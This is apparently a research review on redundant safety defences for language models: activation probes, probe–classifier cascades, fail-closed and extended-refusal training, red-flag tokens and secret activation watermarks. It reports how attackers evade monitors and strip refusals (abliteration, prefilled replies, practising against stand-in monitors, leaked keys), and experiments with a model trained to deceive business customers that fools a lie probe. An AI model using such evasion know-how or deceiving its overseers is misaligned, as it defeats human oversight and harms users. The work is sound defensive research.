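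The researchers also trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the probe that did best on validation data. Compared with a typical probe of the same design, this reduced the error by a median of 0.3 percentage points. Changing from the linear probe averaged over tokens to the best design reduced it by 3.9 points. This suggests that variance between training runs caused a fairly small part of the error. It doesn't directly measure the benefit of an ensemble, which would average the probes instead of keeping the best one.

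The table also shows that the windowed probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the text, but about twice as many of the newly disguised attacks. If either could raise the alarm, the pair would miss no more than the lower of the two figures in each column, but it would raise the false alarms of both.

Kramár and colleagues instead combined a probe with a larger model in a cascade, where the probe decided clear cases and passed uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With about 8% of cases passed on, the cascade had a lower error than either detector alone, and it could match the larger model at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Passing on more cases eventually increased the error, so the probe must have been right about some cases that the larger model got wrong. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost saving is much better established than the gain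 in accuracy. Adaptive attacks remain unsolved. Every detector with acceptable false alarms missed a substantial share even of the disguised requests, which another model had rewritten in one attempt without feedback from the monitor.

### A probe paired with a separate classifier

The best evidence for combining detectors that work in different ways comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which fitted a linear probe to the joined activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. It tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of ordinary chats, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. Probes that read fewer layers did consistently worse, so the extra layers supplied useful evidence. This doesn't show that the layers were redundant, because the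 same pattern would appear whether they held noisy copies of one signal or different signals.

The researchers then averaged the probe's score with that of a separate classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The pair let through fewer attacks than either detector alone and beat a pair of separate classifiers that cost more to run. It probably beat that pair because its members made less similar judgements. The rank correlation between their scores on the attacks was lower than between the two separate classifiers' scores, even though all three detectors had learned from the same kind of data. Lower variance can't explain the difference, since both pairs benefited from averaging.

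The researchers chose the weights in each average to get the best result on the test set, which exaggerates the gain. The exaggeration is probably small for the probe and classifier, because equal weights did nearly as well. A more important limitation is that the test used recorded attacks, none of them designed to evade this pair.

Anthropic did test a complete system on live attackers. In that system, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 screens every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic. The final score for an escalated exchange is

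$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

During a month of real traffic, the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. Attackers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious vulnerability, which the paper defines as an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. In an earlier cascade without a probe, attackers found five such vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts.

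The paper calls this its strongest result for robustness, but the counts are too small to establish an improvement. At the earlier cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, with an almost even chance of finding at most one. The reduction in computation is much clearer, since the new system needed about an eighth as much.

The order of the detectors matters for redundancy. A separate classifier reads text, so further training of the guarded model can't erase the classifier's signal. This probably makes it the closest thing in these experiments to a backup that fails independently. But in a cascade, the classifier never receives exchanges that the probe scores as safe. If the probe's signal faded, nearly everything would get through, however good the classifier was. Cunningham and colleagues warned in 2025 that a cascade's better score on a fixed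 test might not carry over if attackers could reliably avoid triggering the first stage. A developer who wants a backup as well as a saving could also send the classifier a random sample of low-scoring traffic. The sample wouldn't catch most attacks, but it could reveal that the probe had stopped working.

### Reading layers and tokens together

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of combining layers to detect statements that a model has reason to regard as false. They collected 163,016 labelled transcripts in 28 families, such as deception games and false reports of tool outputs. All their probes used six layers, spread between 30% and 90% of the way through the model.

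Two of the designs were ensembles that fitted a separate probe to the last token at each layer and averaged the scores. One used linear probes and the other small neural networks. The other two designs read all the tokens in the final exchange. The axial probe is a small transformer that attends across tokens and then across layers, so it can learn how a reading at one token or layer changes the meaning of a reading at another. A simpler design, EFC, joins the layers at each token and then measures how the resulting features vary together across tokens.

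The main test was SHADE-Arena, in which an AI agent carries out an ordinary task and, in some runs, a secret side task. After each action, the researchers added a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". When the agent was Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, the AUROC was 0.89 for the linear ensemble, 0.94 for the ensemble of small networks, and 0.98 for both axial and EFC. On the other larger models, the AUROCs of all four designs were within 0.05 of one another.

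The improvement on Kimi K3 probably comes more from extracting more information than from reducing noise. The ensembles already averaged six layers, which should have removed much of the noise, and they still did worse. Using small networks instead of linear probes closed about half the gap, so some of the evidence must have been nonlinear. The rest of the gap could come from reading more tokens or from reading the layers jointly. The comparison can't separate these two effects because axial and EFC do both.

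The probes' advantage is clearer in recall at a low false-positive rate than in AUROC. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe for each of the three largest agents flagged more of the harmful steps than Kimi K3 did when it read the transcript. On Qwen3.5-397B, the EFC probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more. The researchers set all the thresholds on the test data, so every detector's figures may be optimistic. The probes kept improving with more training data, up to the full dataset, so a developer with a fixed budget might gain more from adding varied examples than from fitting another probe to the existing ones.

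Combining probes from several layers offers limited protection if a model is trained to evade them. Such training weakened multi-layer ensembles, though less than it weakened single probes.

Another experiment by Hollinsworth and colleagues shows a failure that extra probes would be unlikely to fix. They trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so, while behaving normally with free users. When the model denied the goal to a business customer, the axial probe caught 94% of the lies at a 2% false-positive rate. When it made the same denial to a free user, the probe flagged 2%, no more than chance. The researchers suggest that in its free-user role the model doesn't treat the denial as false. If so, this is a common-cause failure, because the model never produces a clear signal of lying for any probe to read.

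## Can a model be trained to keep several independent refusal mechanisms?

If extra probes have no signal to detect, a developer may have to change the model itself. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, ran the closest existing test of deliberate redundancy. They trained models to keep refusing harmful requests after losing every internal direction that had previously controlled refusal. Their main results, and those of related methods, measure how often models refuse, not a monitor's recall.

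### Several features, one point of failure

A fail-closed system defaults to a safe state when part of it breaks, like a gate that stays shut in a power cut. Coalson and Hong argue that current chat models fail open instead. These models have several refusal-related directions, but the others don't take over when the best-known one is removed. Removing it from four models raised the share of 200 harmful prompts that got a harmful response, as classed by an automated judge, from at most 2.5% to between 60% and 92%.

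Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, seem to exploit the same weakness. All six kinds that Coalson and Hong studied reduced activation along the refusal direction, by up to 83%. To test whether this reduction causes jailbreaks to succeed, they used a version of Gemma 2 9B with extra refusal training. One attack cut activation along that model's refusal direction by 96.4% and succeeded 82% of the time. Restoring the lost activation while the model answered lowered the success rate to 0%, whereas adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80%.

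### The training loop

Each round of the method has four steps.

1. Search the current model for a direction that controls refusal, using the optimisation method of Wollschläger and colleagues.
2. Add this direction to the list of all those found so far, and build an operation that removes everything on the list.
3. Apply the operation at every layer and token while the model processes harmful prompts, and train the model to refuse anyway.
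4. Train the model on harmless prompts too, with nothing removed, to keep its answers close to the original model's.

The removal in step 2 needs some care because the directions may overlap. Suppose an activation is $(3, 4, 5)$, one refusal direction is $(1, 0, 0)$ and another is $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. Removing the first leaves $(0, 4, 5)$, and then removing the second leaves $(-2, 2, 5)$, which has a component along the first direction again. To avoid this, the method removes the whole span, meaning every mixture of the listed directions. If the columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors that cover the span of $r_1, \dots, r_k$, an activation $h$ becomes

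$$h' = h - Q_k Q_k^\top h$$

which in the example leaves $(0, 0, 5)$. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\left[-\sum_t \log f_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t};\ h \to h')\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(f_{\theta_0} \,\|\, f_\theta\big)\right]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the target response, $f_{\theta_0}$ is the original model and $f_\theta$ is the one in training. The first term is small when the model gives a high probability to the refusal despite the removal. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models predict the next token with identical probabilities and grows as their predictions diverge.

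Coalson and Hong ran ten rounds with $\lambda = 1$, using 5,000 harmful prompts, 4,500 ordinary instructions and 200 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Without the second term ($\lambda = 0$), Gemma 2 2B answered only 40.8% of harmless test prompts. The target responses came from the original version of each model, with one exception for Llama 2 7B, which already refused too many harmless prompts. When they used ready-made responses from other sources instead, attacks on Gemma 2 2B succeeded nearly twice as often, perhaps because the model was also learning an unfamiliar style.

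### Resistance to jailbreaks

The team tested five models against six kinds of jailbreak, and optimised three of the six separately against each trained model. Average attack success fell to 1.6%, and the reductions for individual models ranged from 90.3% to 97.3%.

| Model | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Borderline harmless prompts answered, before | Borderline harmless prompts answered, after |
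|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% | 1.0% | 72% | 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% | 0.5% | 98% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% | 1.1% | 98% | 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% | 4.6% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5% | 1.1% | 94% | 96% |

The trained models complied with 88.5% of harmless prompts on average, compared with 95.4% for the original models. Both figures combine two tests. The trained models answered about 97% of ordinary instructions but only 80% of borderline prompts, which look harmful but aren't. The figures for single models are rough because there were only 50 borderline prompts, but Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B clearly became more reluctant to answer.

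Gemma 2 9B also had the worst remaining weakness. One attack that disguises the request still succeeded against it 21.5% of the time, down from 82%. In a separate test, an attacker could retry each request up to 7,200 times with random variations. The success rate was 14% on Llama 2 7B, down from 98% before training, and 12% on Gemma 2 2B, down from 82%.

It isn't clear that redundancy explains the jailbreak results. Latent adversarial training (LAT), an older method that disturbs a model's activations while teaching it to refuse, had an average attack success rate of 2.1%, against 1.6% for fail-closed training. The difference just missed statistical significance ($p = 0.051$), and LAT did better on two of the five models. However, models trained with LAT complied with fewer harmless prompts, 77.6% against 88.5%. The two methods differed much more when the attacker could edit activations.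 On four models, Coalson and Hong searched each trained model afresh for its most important refusal direction and removed it. Attack success then averaged 22.4% for LAT and 2.5% for fail-closed training. So a model can resist jailbreaks well while depending heavily on one direction, and removing that direction is the better test of whether training has created backups.

The jailbreak results may look slightly better than they should, because the team chose the best of ten checkpoints using five of the six kinds of attack used in the evaluation, though with different prompts. The team acknowledges that automated judges make mistakes. They also did not test models trained to reason before answering, which might refuse through nonlinear mechanisms that the method doesn't target.

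### Are the refusal mechanisms really independent?

To test independence, Coalson and Hong removed the ten directions cumulatively from the trained Llama 3 8B. Attack success rose from 0% to only 1% with all ten removed. In a variant of the training that removed only the newest direction in each round, the model could keep using the older ones, and attack success climbed steadily to 97% in the same test. Finding many refusal directions is therefore not enough, because the model must also be trained to refuse with all of them removed at once.

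This is strong evidence that the model has some way of refusing that lies outside the ten directions. It is weaker evidence for ten independent mechanisms, because the last round of training rewards the model for refusing with those directions removed. A more direct way to test redundancy would be to disable the remaining mechanism and check whether any of the ten can produce refusals alone.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment that added each direction to activations on harmless prompts. In Llama 3 8B, five of the ten directions brought compliance below 80%, and three brought it below 10%. In each of the two Gemma models, only two directions brought it below 10%. So each model seems to have two or three powerful triggers for refusal, not ten.

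The later directions in Llama 3 8B are especially doubtful. The first five were two to three times as active on harmful prompts as on harmless ones, but the last five had almost no activation on either. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds taught the model to refuse through nonlinear mechanisms. Alternatively, the later directions may have been close to combinations of earlier ones. The search would allow this, because it accepts a candidate of length 1 if the part of it outside the span of the earlier directions is longer than 0.00001.

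The loss also doesn't ensure that the copies last. Once a direction is on the list, training on harmful prompts always removes it, so nothing in the first term rewards the model for keeping it. Old directions could fade while new ones form. Most seem to have survived, since seven or eight of the ten were still significantly more active on harmful than on harmless prompts at the end of training in all three models tested. But a developer shouldn't rely on this. Removing a different random subset of directions at each step would force each one to work when others are missing.

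Copies of a refusal mechanism that are built to survive the removal of directions can still have a common-cause failure, in which a different attack defeats all of them. Llama 3 8B kept refusing after losing ten directions, but it gave harmful answers 83.5–87.5% of the time when an attacker could write the first few words of its reply. The same attack succeeded at most 5.5% of the time on Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, so the weakness isn't inherent in the method.

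### Removing one direction at random

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, had earlier tried a simpler method called DeepRefusal. It finds one refusal direction $\hat r$ before training and never updates it. During training, it removes that direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens while teaching the model to refuse:

$$h' = h - q_l\, m_{l,t}\, \hat r \hat r^\top h$$

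Here $q_l$ is 1 with probability $p$ for each layer and 0 otherwise, and $m_{l,t}$ is drawn the same way for each token within a layer. A given activation therefore loses the direction with probability $p^2$. Some training examples also begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, so the model learns to stop partway through such an answer and refuse.

The choice of $p$ had a large effect on Llama 3 8B. In these tests, the attacker recalculated the refusal direction on the trained model and removed it everywhere.

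| $p$ | Activations losing the direction in training | Attack success after removal | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

When the old direction was removed infrequently, the model could probably keep using it at the layers and tokens where it remained. Only frequent removal forced the model to find another way to refuse. Removing the direction even more often made the model refuse nearly half of the borderline harmless prompts in the test.

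Xie and colleagues report that DeepRefusal reduced attack success by about 95% across four models. But the results on Llama 2 7B suggest that training can move a refusal mechanism instead of duplicating it. Removing the original model's refusal direction had no effect on the trained model, with attack success at 0.0%. When attackers instead removed a direction recalculated on the trained model, they succeeded 36.9% of the time, so refusal partly depended on this new direction. Attacks that disguise a request as a coding task still succeeded 73.5% of the time on Mistral 7B.

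Xie and colleagues tried updating the direction during training, but the new directions were unstable, and attack success after removal was 75.8% on Llama 3 8B. Fail-closed training also updates its directions, but keeping the old ones on the list probably stops the model from reverting to them. Coalson and Hong's comparison supports keeping the old directions. After they removed an optimised direction from Llama 3 8B, attack success was 37.5% with DeepRefusal and 17% with fail-closed training. On the newer Granite 4.1 8B, however, DeepRefusal resisted jailbreaks better, with an average attack success of 0.7% compared with 1.9% for fail-closed training. But the model trained with DeepRefusal answered only 64.9% of harmless prompts, compared with 99.8% for the fail-closed model.

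Some later results for this family of defences are more modest. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) simulated direction removal during training, which cut attack success on an otherwise undefended model only from 93% to 49%. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, tested seven defences on eight models and gave each a combined score for harm, response quality and retained knowledge. ReFAT, which also trains a model to refuse without its refusal direction, scored worse than no defence on five of the eight models. This could be partly due to the reimplementation, since Coalson and Hong found no official code for ReFAT and couldn't reproduce its published results.

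In a test of the seven defences on Llama 3.2 1B, 100 steps of training on harmful examples brought each defended model's harm score within 0.07 of the undefended model's 0.727. The test didn't include DeepRefusal or fail-closed training, but there is no obvious reason to expect either to do much better, since an attacker who retrains the weights isn't limited to removing directions.

### Longer refusals and varied openings

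Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, changed only the training text. Abliteration means editing a refusal direction out of a model's weights. They suspected that short, formulaic refusals concentrate the refusal signal in one direction, so they had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful prompts. Each response included a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical explanation. They trained three small models on these responses and 5,711 harmless examples.

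After abliteration, the three trained models still refused 90.9–96.7% of harmful prompts, compared with 13.6–20.7% for the ordinary versions. The attack also damaged their other abilities more. The trained Llama 2 7B fell from 46.4% to 41.8% on a test of general knowledge, and 11% of its responses became incoherent. The judge classed responses only as safe or unsafe, so it may have counted some of the incoherent ones as refusals. Fail-closed training had a similar effect when Coalson and Hong disabled individual neurons associated with safety. Three of the four original models reached 85% attack success with less than an 8% loss of accuracy on other tasks, whereas the trained models lost about 19% before reaching that point. If refusal shares more components with useful abilities, attackers have to do more damage to those abilities to remove it.

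Labunets offers a more precise account of why formulaic refusals are fragile, based on OLMo-2 1B. Training a model to begin a refusal with token $r$ produces a gradient at the last layer of

$$g = Wp - w_r$$

where $w_r$ is the vector the model uses to score that token, and $Wp$ is the average of all such vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently assigns. If every refusal begins with "I'm sorry", every example pushes the activation towards the same $w_r$. Stable rank, the measure of how widely a signal is spread, makes this exact for the matrix that lists the target first tokens:

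$$\mathrm{sr}(E_r) = \frac{1}{\max_k f_k}$$

where $f_k$ is the share of refusals that begin with token $k$. If 80% of refusals start with "I", the stable rank is 1.25. With 16 equally common openings, it is 16.

The gradients spread less than this because the $Wp$ term and the model's other layers distort the pattern, but they follow the same trend. Labunets paired 80 harmful prompts with refusals drawn from pools of 1 to 16 openings, without training the model. More openings raised the stable rank of the gradients, and the spread roughly doubled between the last layer and the middle layer where the refusal direction is most effective.

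Labunets trained copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 openings. The study compared the copies at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the questions. Copies trained on more openings had a higher stable rank in their middle and late layers, and removing a single direction reduced their refusals less.

This method takes few resources and plausibly makes refusals harder to remove, but the evidence comes from one small model, and the attack removed only one direction. A higher stable rank doesn't establish that the model has backup refusal mechanisms, because specialised refusals for different questions would also raise it.

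The extended refusals may owe some of their success to the same effect. They begin with an overview of the prompt's topic, such as email spoofing or shoplifting, so their opening words vary from prompt to prompt. A simpler possible explanation is that the model refuses only after the overview, so activations at the end of the prompt, where abliteration normally looks for the refusal direction, may not yet contain the decision to refuse. In that case, the signal has moved to later tokens, and a probe that reads only the end of the prompt could also miss it.

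### Do probes still work after this training?

Nobody has reported a probe's recall before and after any of these methods, but a few secondary measurements give some idea of how it might change.

In the fail-closed Llama 3 8B, the first five directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.07–0.08 with activations on harmful prompts, and at most 0.03 on harmless ones. Two of the jailbreaks suppressed the first two directions by 53–58%, to about 0.03–0.04, which is close to the harmless level. The same attacks suppressed the next three by only 25–45%, to about 0.04–0.06. A monitor that read all five might therefore keep some signal after losing most of it in the first two. But these figures are averages over prompts and layers, and we can't estimate the monitor's recall from them without knowing how much individual prompts vary. Every attack also weakened all five directions, which suggests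 that they partly fail together.

Abu Shairah and colleagues measured the distance between the average harmful and average harmless activations after abliteration. They argue that the models keep refusing because extended refusals preserve this separation.

| Model | Refusals after abliteration, ordinary | Refusals after abliteration, extended | Distance after abliteration, ordinary | Distance after abliteration, extended |
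|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 83.3 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 67.0 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 47.5 | 65.0 |

The Llama results don't fit this explanation. The ordinary model kept a larger distance than the extended-refusal model but refused far less often. Evidently, separation that a probe could use doesn't necessarily make the model refuse.

*INSEP* demonstrates this much more directly, because its training deliberately separates the two. The method trains a model so that harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the difference between their averages, without changing its refusals or harmless answers. An attacker who calculates that difference then gets a nearly useless direction. Brugere and colleagues fitted two linear probes to Llama 3.2 1B before and after this training. One used the difference between the averages, and the other also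 accounted for correlated noise, which makes it a better detector.

| Direction | AUROC, before | AUROC, after | Harm score when removed, before | Harm score when removed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 0.997 | 0.488 | 0.540 | 0.032 |
| Allowing for correlated noise | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.395 | 0.036 |

The training made refusals much more robust, but the simple probe then did no better than chance. The better probe still worked almost perfectly after refitting, yet removing its direction no longer affected refusal. Even before the training, attacking the better probe's direction was less effective than attacking the simple probe's. A developer therefore can't infer from a model's refusals that a probe works, or from a probe's accuracy that its direction controls refusal.

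The AUROC of 0.999 is limited evidence that this direction would make a reliable monitor. Both sets of prompts came from the pool used in training, and the same direction already separates them at the first layer, so it may reflect subject matter and wording more than any recognition of harm. AUROC can also stay high while the classes move closer together. In a longer training run, the distance between the classes, measured in units of noise, fell from 18.6 to 4.7 at the normal stopping point and to 2.7 after six times as much training, but the AUROC never dropped below 0.97.

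Both probes in the table were refitted after the training, so the experiment doesn't show how well a probe fitted beforehand would have worked. This hasn't been measured for fail-closed training either, but it would be easy to do because Coalson and Hong have released their code. A developer could fit a probe to the original model, run the ten rounds of training, and compare the original and refitted probes' recall on jailbroken prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. Repeating the comparison with each refusal direction removed in turn would test whether the new mechanisms are copies that a monitor can use.

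## Can a signal be trained into a model purely for a monitor to read?

Fail-closed training gives a model more ways to refuse, and any benefit to a probe is a side effect. A developer could instead train the model to produce a signal used only to trigger a monitor. The developer would then know exactly where the signal is and could keep its location secret. Experiments with such signals mostly measure how many harmful responses a monitor catches, so they are more direct evidence about monitoring than results on refusals are. But most used only one copy of the signal per model, so they provide limited evidence about redundancy.

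### A flag in the vocabulary

The simplest such signal is an extra token. *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens* (Xhonneux, Dobre et al., 2025) trained three small chat models to predict a special token whenever they wrote something harmful. Two penalties based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence kept the rest of the output close to the original model's, one for text after the flag and the other for harmless conversations. The provider checks the token's probability as the model writes and removes the token before the user sees the response.

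The researchers counted a defence as successful if the model either refused or raised the flag. By that measure, nearly all attacks that didn't need the model's weights failed. When the researchers then removed the refusal direction, the flag still appeared in Llama 3.2 3B, but harmful responses got past both defences in Mistral and Phi-3.5. The flag was therefore an unreliable backup for refusal in those two models, because one edit could disable both. The researchers suggest that the attack's settings or the models' original safety training might explain the difference.

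They also stored the flag training for the Llama model in a LoRA module, a small set of weights that a developer can add to an existing model. After an attacker fine-tuned the model to comply with harmful requests, adding the module restored much of the detection. This kind of backup needs no second copy inside the model, but it works only if the provider still controls the model after fine-tuning.

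Planted signals have a precedent in image classifiers. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019) describes a defence that trains hidden weak spots, called trapdoors, into a classifier. The owner records the pattern of activations that each trapdoor produces and flags any image that produces a similar pattern. The owner can plant several trapdoors for each label to resist attackers who know about the defence.

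### How activation watermarking works

An activation watermark puts the signal in the model's activations, along a direction that only the provider knows. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Safety Monitoring of Language Models via Activation Watermarking*, start from a secret key, which is a random seed. For each chosen layer $\ell$, the seed generates a direction $w_\ell$ by drawing every entry from a bell curve. A random direction with thousands of entries is almost perpendicular to any given activation, so it has no particular meaning to the model before training. The method measures how well the activation $h_t^\ell$ for token $t$ lines up with the key, and adds up the results over the chosen layers:

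$$c_t = \sum_{\ell \in L} \frac{\langle h_t^\ell, w_\ell \rangle}{\lVert h_t^\ell \rVert\, \lVert w_\ell \rVert}$$

The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on harmful and harmless responses from a public dataset. The loss for each response $x$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \begin{cases} \sum_{t \in J}\left[\mathrm{KL}_t - \lambda\, \omega_t\, c_t\right] & \text{if } x \text{ is harmful} \\[4pt] \sum_{t \in J}\left[\mathrm{KL}_t + \lambda\, \omega_t\, c_t\right] & \text{if } x \text{ is harmless} \end{cases}$$

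where $\mathrm{KL}_t$ penalises next-token predictions that differ from those of a frozen copy of the original model, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the watermark. The sum covers a set of tokens $J$, over which the weight $\omega_t$ rises steadily from 0 to 1. In a harmful response, $J$ starts at the first token that a separate safety model, Qwen3Guard-Stream, judges to be unsafe. In a harmless one, it covers the whole response.

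Minimising this loss turns activations towards the key in harmful responses and away from it in harmless ones. The paper describes the goal for harmless responses as a right angle to the key, but under its formula a cosine below zero reduces the loss further.

To check a new response, the provider takes a weighted average of the cosines over all its tokens:

$$T_k = \frac{\sum_t \omega_t\, c_t}{\sum_t \omega_t}$$

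The monitor raises an alarm if $T_k$ exceeds a threshold, which the provider sets using harmless responses. This check takes almost no computation, and the fine-tuning took about four hours on one graphics processor. The formula allows for several layers, but the tested models used only one, and a late layer worked best.

Averaging can make a short harmful passage hard to detect, as it can with ordinary probes. Aremu and colleagues found that the monitor sometimes missed responses whose harmful content was sparse or indirect.

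The direction is random, but the model learns what counts as harmful from the dataset's labels and from Qwen3Guard-Stream. The paper compares the method to distilling a text-based monitor into the model's activations. If a provider ran this watermark alongside a text classifier from the same family, both might therefore miss the same harmful content.

### How much the watermark catches

The main test used an automated search for prompts that make the model respond harmfully. In its harder version, the attacker also practised evading a stand-in for the monitor. The stand-in was another text classifier for the two text classifiers, a newly trained probe for the probe, and a detector with the wrong key for the watermark.

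| Monitor | AUROC, ordinary search | Harmful responses missed after practice, at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, reading text | 0.41 | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard, reading text | 0.79 | 79% |
| Probe on activations | 0.87 | 93% |
| Activation watermark | 0.90 | 37% |

Practice helped the attacker most against the ordinary probe, whose miss rate rose from 75% to 93%. Aremu and colleagues point out that any new probe recovers the same natural direction, so an attacker can train their own probe and use it to prepare. An attacker who has only a model with a different key can't recover a random direction this way.

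The watermark still isn't a strong monitor. Across four kinds of attack not designed to evade it, it missed between 34% and 68% of harmful responses at a 1% false-positive rate, despite an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96. The ordinary probe did better on one of the four, missing 33% compared with the watermark's 46%.

The watermark's best result is also odd. The watermark missed 68% of harmful responses from the ordinary search, but only 37% after the attacker had practised. The paper's explanation is that learning to evade one random key doesn't help an attacker evade another. That could explain why practice didn't help, but the miss rate should then have stayed near 68% instead of falling. The two figures probably come from different mixes of responses, so the difference between them doesn't measure the benefit of secrecy.

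The watermark had a fairly small effect on the model's other abilities. Averaged over ten random seeds, scores on seven benchmarks changed by between +0.1 and −2.2 percentage points, with the largest drop in programming. The 1.7-point drop in school mathematics was about as large as the variation between seeds, so it may be partly noise. A model with several watermarks might lose more ability.

### Secrecy as a source of independence

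Copies of a natural signal tend to share weaknesses, partly because an attacker can find them all in the same way. Separate secret keys might prevent this. To test the idea, Aremu and colleagues collected prompts for each key that produced harmful responses without setting off the matching detector, then tried these prompts against detectors with other keys. The other detectors missed 24–59% of them, 37% on average.

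The researchers next looked for prompts that got past four keys at once. Of 1,000 candidates, 16 did, or 1.6%. If each key independently missed 37%, the expected share would be $0.37^4$, or 1.9%. Six of the 16 prompts, or 37.5%, also got past a fifth key that the researchers had held back. That rate is almost exactly the average for prompts that had got past only one key.

This result is much better than it would be if many misses had a shared cause. Under the beta-factor model, a fraction of misses have a cause that affects every backup. Suppose each key missed 37% of candidates and a fifth of those misses had a shared cause. About 8% of candidates would then get past four keys, and about 93% of those would also get past the fifth. The observed figures are far lower. The fifth key's miss rate was measured on only 16 prompts, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 18% to 61%, but even at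 61%, only about 3% of misses would have a shared cause.

This is direct evidence about a monitor's detection rate, and it suggests that trained signals can fail nearly independently under some attacks. But the comparison between 1.6% and 1.9% is rough. A candidate passed the filter only if it produced a harmful response and avoided detection. If only half the candidates produced harmful responses, 3.2% of those got past all four keys, which is more than independence predicts. The 37% miss rate was also measured among prompts that had already escaped one key, and independence requires it to equal the rate among all harmful responses from the same search. Each key in the cross-key comparison was tested on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, so a 1% false-positive rate means two false alarms.

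A more basic limitation is that each key was in a separately fine-tuned model. To evade a second detector, a prompt also had to work on a second set of weights, so differences between the models could account for some of the apparent independence. To get the protection the researchers measured, a provider would have to run every response through several models, which would cost much more than reading several directions in one.

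Secrecy also can't help with responses that produce a weak signal whichever key the provider chose. Aremu and colleagues believe these responses explain the remaining carry-over between keys, and another of their experiments fits this explanation. They developed attacks on a watermarked Mistral model and sent them unchanged to the Qwen model, which had a different key. When the attacks came from an automated search, 31.7% of an unmonitored Qwen model's responses were harmful, but only 0.5% of responses were harmful and escaped the watermark. When the attacks were requests translated into other languages, the figures were 24.2% and 13.2%. A secret key seems to protect well against a search aimed at the monitor, but less well against inputs whose harmfulness the model doesn't mark clearly.

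A key might not stay secret. In all these tests, the attacker could not query the deployed detector, and the paper makes no claim about attackers who can query or read it. Even a visible reaction to an alarm, such as a suspended account, would give an attacker some information. Someone with the weights could probably estimate the key from the model's activations. If training includes the monitor's score, no one needs to discover the key, because the gradient already depends on it.

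Watermarks in generated text and images offer an analogy for gradual leakage. Aremu, Zhang and Lukas (2026), in *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive*, gave 16 simulated users separate keys. With the keys, detectors matched at least 96% of outputs to the right user for every method tested. For one text watermark, a classifier without the keys identified the right user 73% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, after training on up to 4,000 labelled texts per user. Its accuracy fell to about chance when all users shared a key, so it must have learned patterns that the separate keys left in the text. Users can't see activations, so an activation watermark should be harder to learn from outside. But a provider who relies on secrecy would still need to replace keys from time to time, and each replacement would require more fine-tuning.

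### Would several keys in one model behave alike?

The obvious way to save computation would be to train several keys into one model. If they were at the same layer and the developer simply added their terms to the loss, the result would be only one signal. Let $\hat w_i$ be key $i$ scaled to length 1, and let $W$ be the sum of the $K$ scaled keys. Then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{\langle h, \hat w_i \rangle}{\lVert h \rVert} = \frac{\langle h, W \rangle}{\lVert h \rVert} = \lVert W \rVert \cos(h, W)$$

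The loss would reward alignment with the single direction $W$, exactly as if the developer had chosen one key. The separate readings would then be copies that move together, and removing $W$ would disable them all. Each reading would also be weaker, because the squared cosines with perpendicular keys can't add up to more than 1. With four keys, the cosines could all reach at most 0.5 at the same time.

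Putting the keys in different layers avoids this algebra, but the keys might still fail together. A later layer could compute the second key's signal from the first's, and then an attack that suppressed the first would suppress both. To get copies that work separately, the developer would probably have to train each key with the others removed, as fail-closed training does for refusal directions.

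Aremu and colleagues did train 20 keys into one model, but each key was for a different event. They taught the model facts about 20 invented people, each with a secret such as a password, and gave each person a separate direction. They trained the model's activations to move towards a person's direction when it revealed that person's secret. After training, the highest-scoring direction identified the right person in 80% of disclosures, compared with 5% by chance. The detectors also caught an average of 80% of disclosures at a false-positive rate of one in 10,000. The test had 11,900 negative examples per detector, so that rate amounts to about one false alarm per detector, and the rate could easily be somewhat higher in practice.

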